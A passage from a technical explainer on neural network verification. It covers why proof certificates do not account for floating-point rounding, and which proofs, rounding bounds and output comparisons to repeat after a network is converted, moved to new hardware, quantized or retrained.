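VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proved properties. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Certificates don't solve the rounding problem by themselves, because even a correct proof about exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding. An engineer needs both a checked proof and a bound on how far the deployed program can depart from the network in the proof.

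### Checks to repeat after a change

Developers often change a network after verifying it. They may convert it to another file format, move it to new hardware, quantize it (store its constants with fewer digits to save memory and time) or retrain it. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what changed.

| Change | What can differ | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New file format or software library | Order of operations, settings of layers, rule for ties | Comparison of outputs, rounding bound |
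| New hardware or number of inputs processed together | Order of operations, precision | Comparison of outputs, rounding bound |
| Quantization | Constants, precision, rounding rule | Every proof, or a bound on the change in scores, plus the rounding bound |
| Retraining | All constants | Every proof, the rounding bound, the list of paths, the truth of extracted rules and the measured coverage |

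After a conversion, the engineer should run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare their scores as well as their classes. The test should exercise every type of layer, since an error like the one in the pooling code affects only some settings. If the scores differ by more than rounding can explain, comparing the programs one operation at a time will show where they diverge. *TAO* uses this idea to settle disputes about whether someone else's computer ran a network correctly. It sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation.

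Programs that agree on a sample of inputs may still disagree on others. If the constants are unchanged, the old proof still holds for the exact network, and the engineer only needs to show that the proof's margin exceeds the new program's rounding bound. If the proof has no margin, as at the robot's tie line, the engineer can shrink the region slightly and prove the property for the smaller region.

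Quantization changes the exact network as well as the rounding. In Murray's results, when the three original image classifiers ran with 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at values of ε between about 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers. The engineer can verify the quantized network from scratch, or prove that its scores stay close enough to the original's for the old proofs to still apply. Either way, the engineer needs a new rounding bound.

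Retraining usually doesn't change the safety properties themselves, but the engineer should recheck any that refer to values inside the network before starting new proofs.

Counterexamples from earlier versions of the network are a quick first test for any new version. Checking each one takes a single run of the network, and if the new version still gives a forbidden answer, that shows the property fails without running a verifier.
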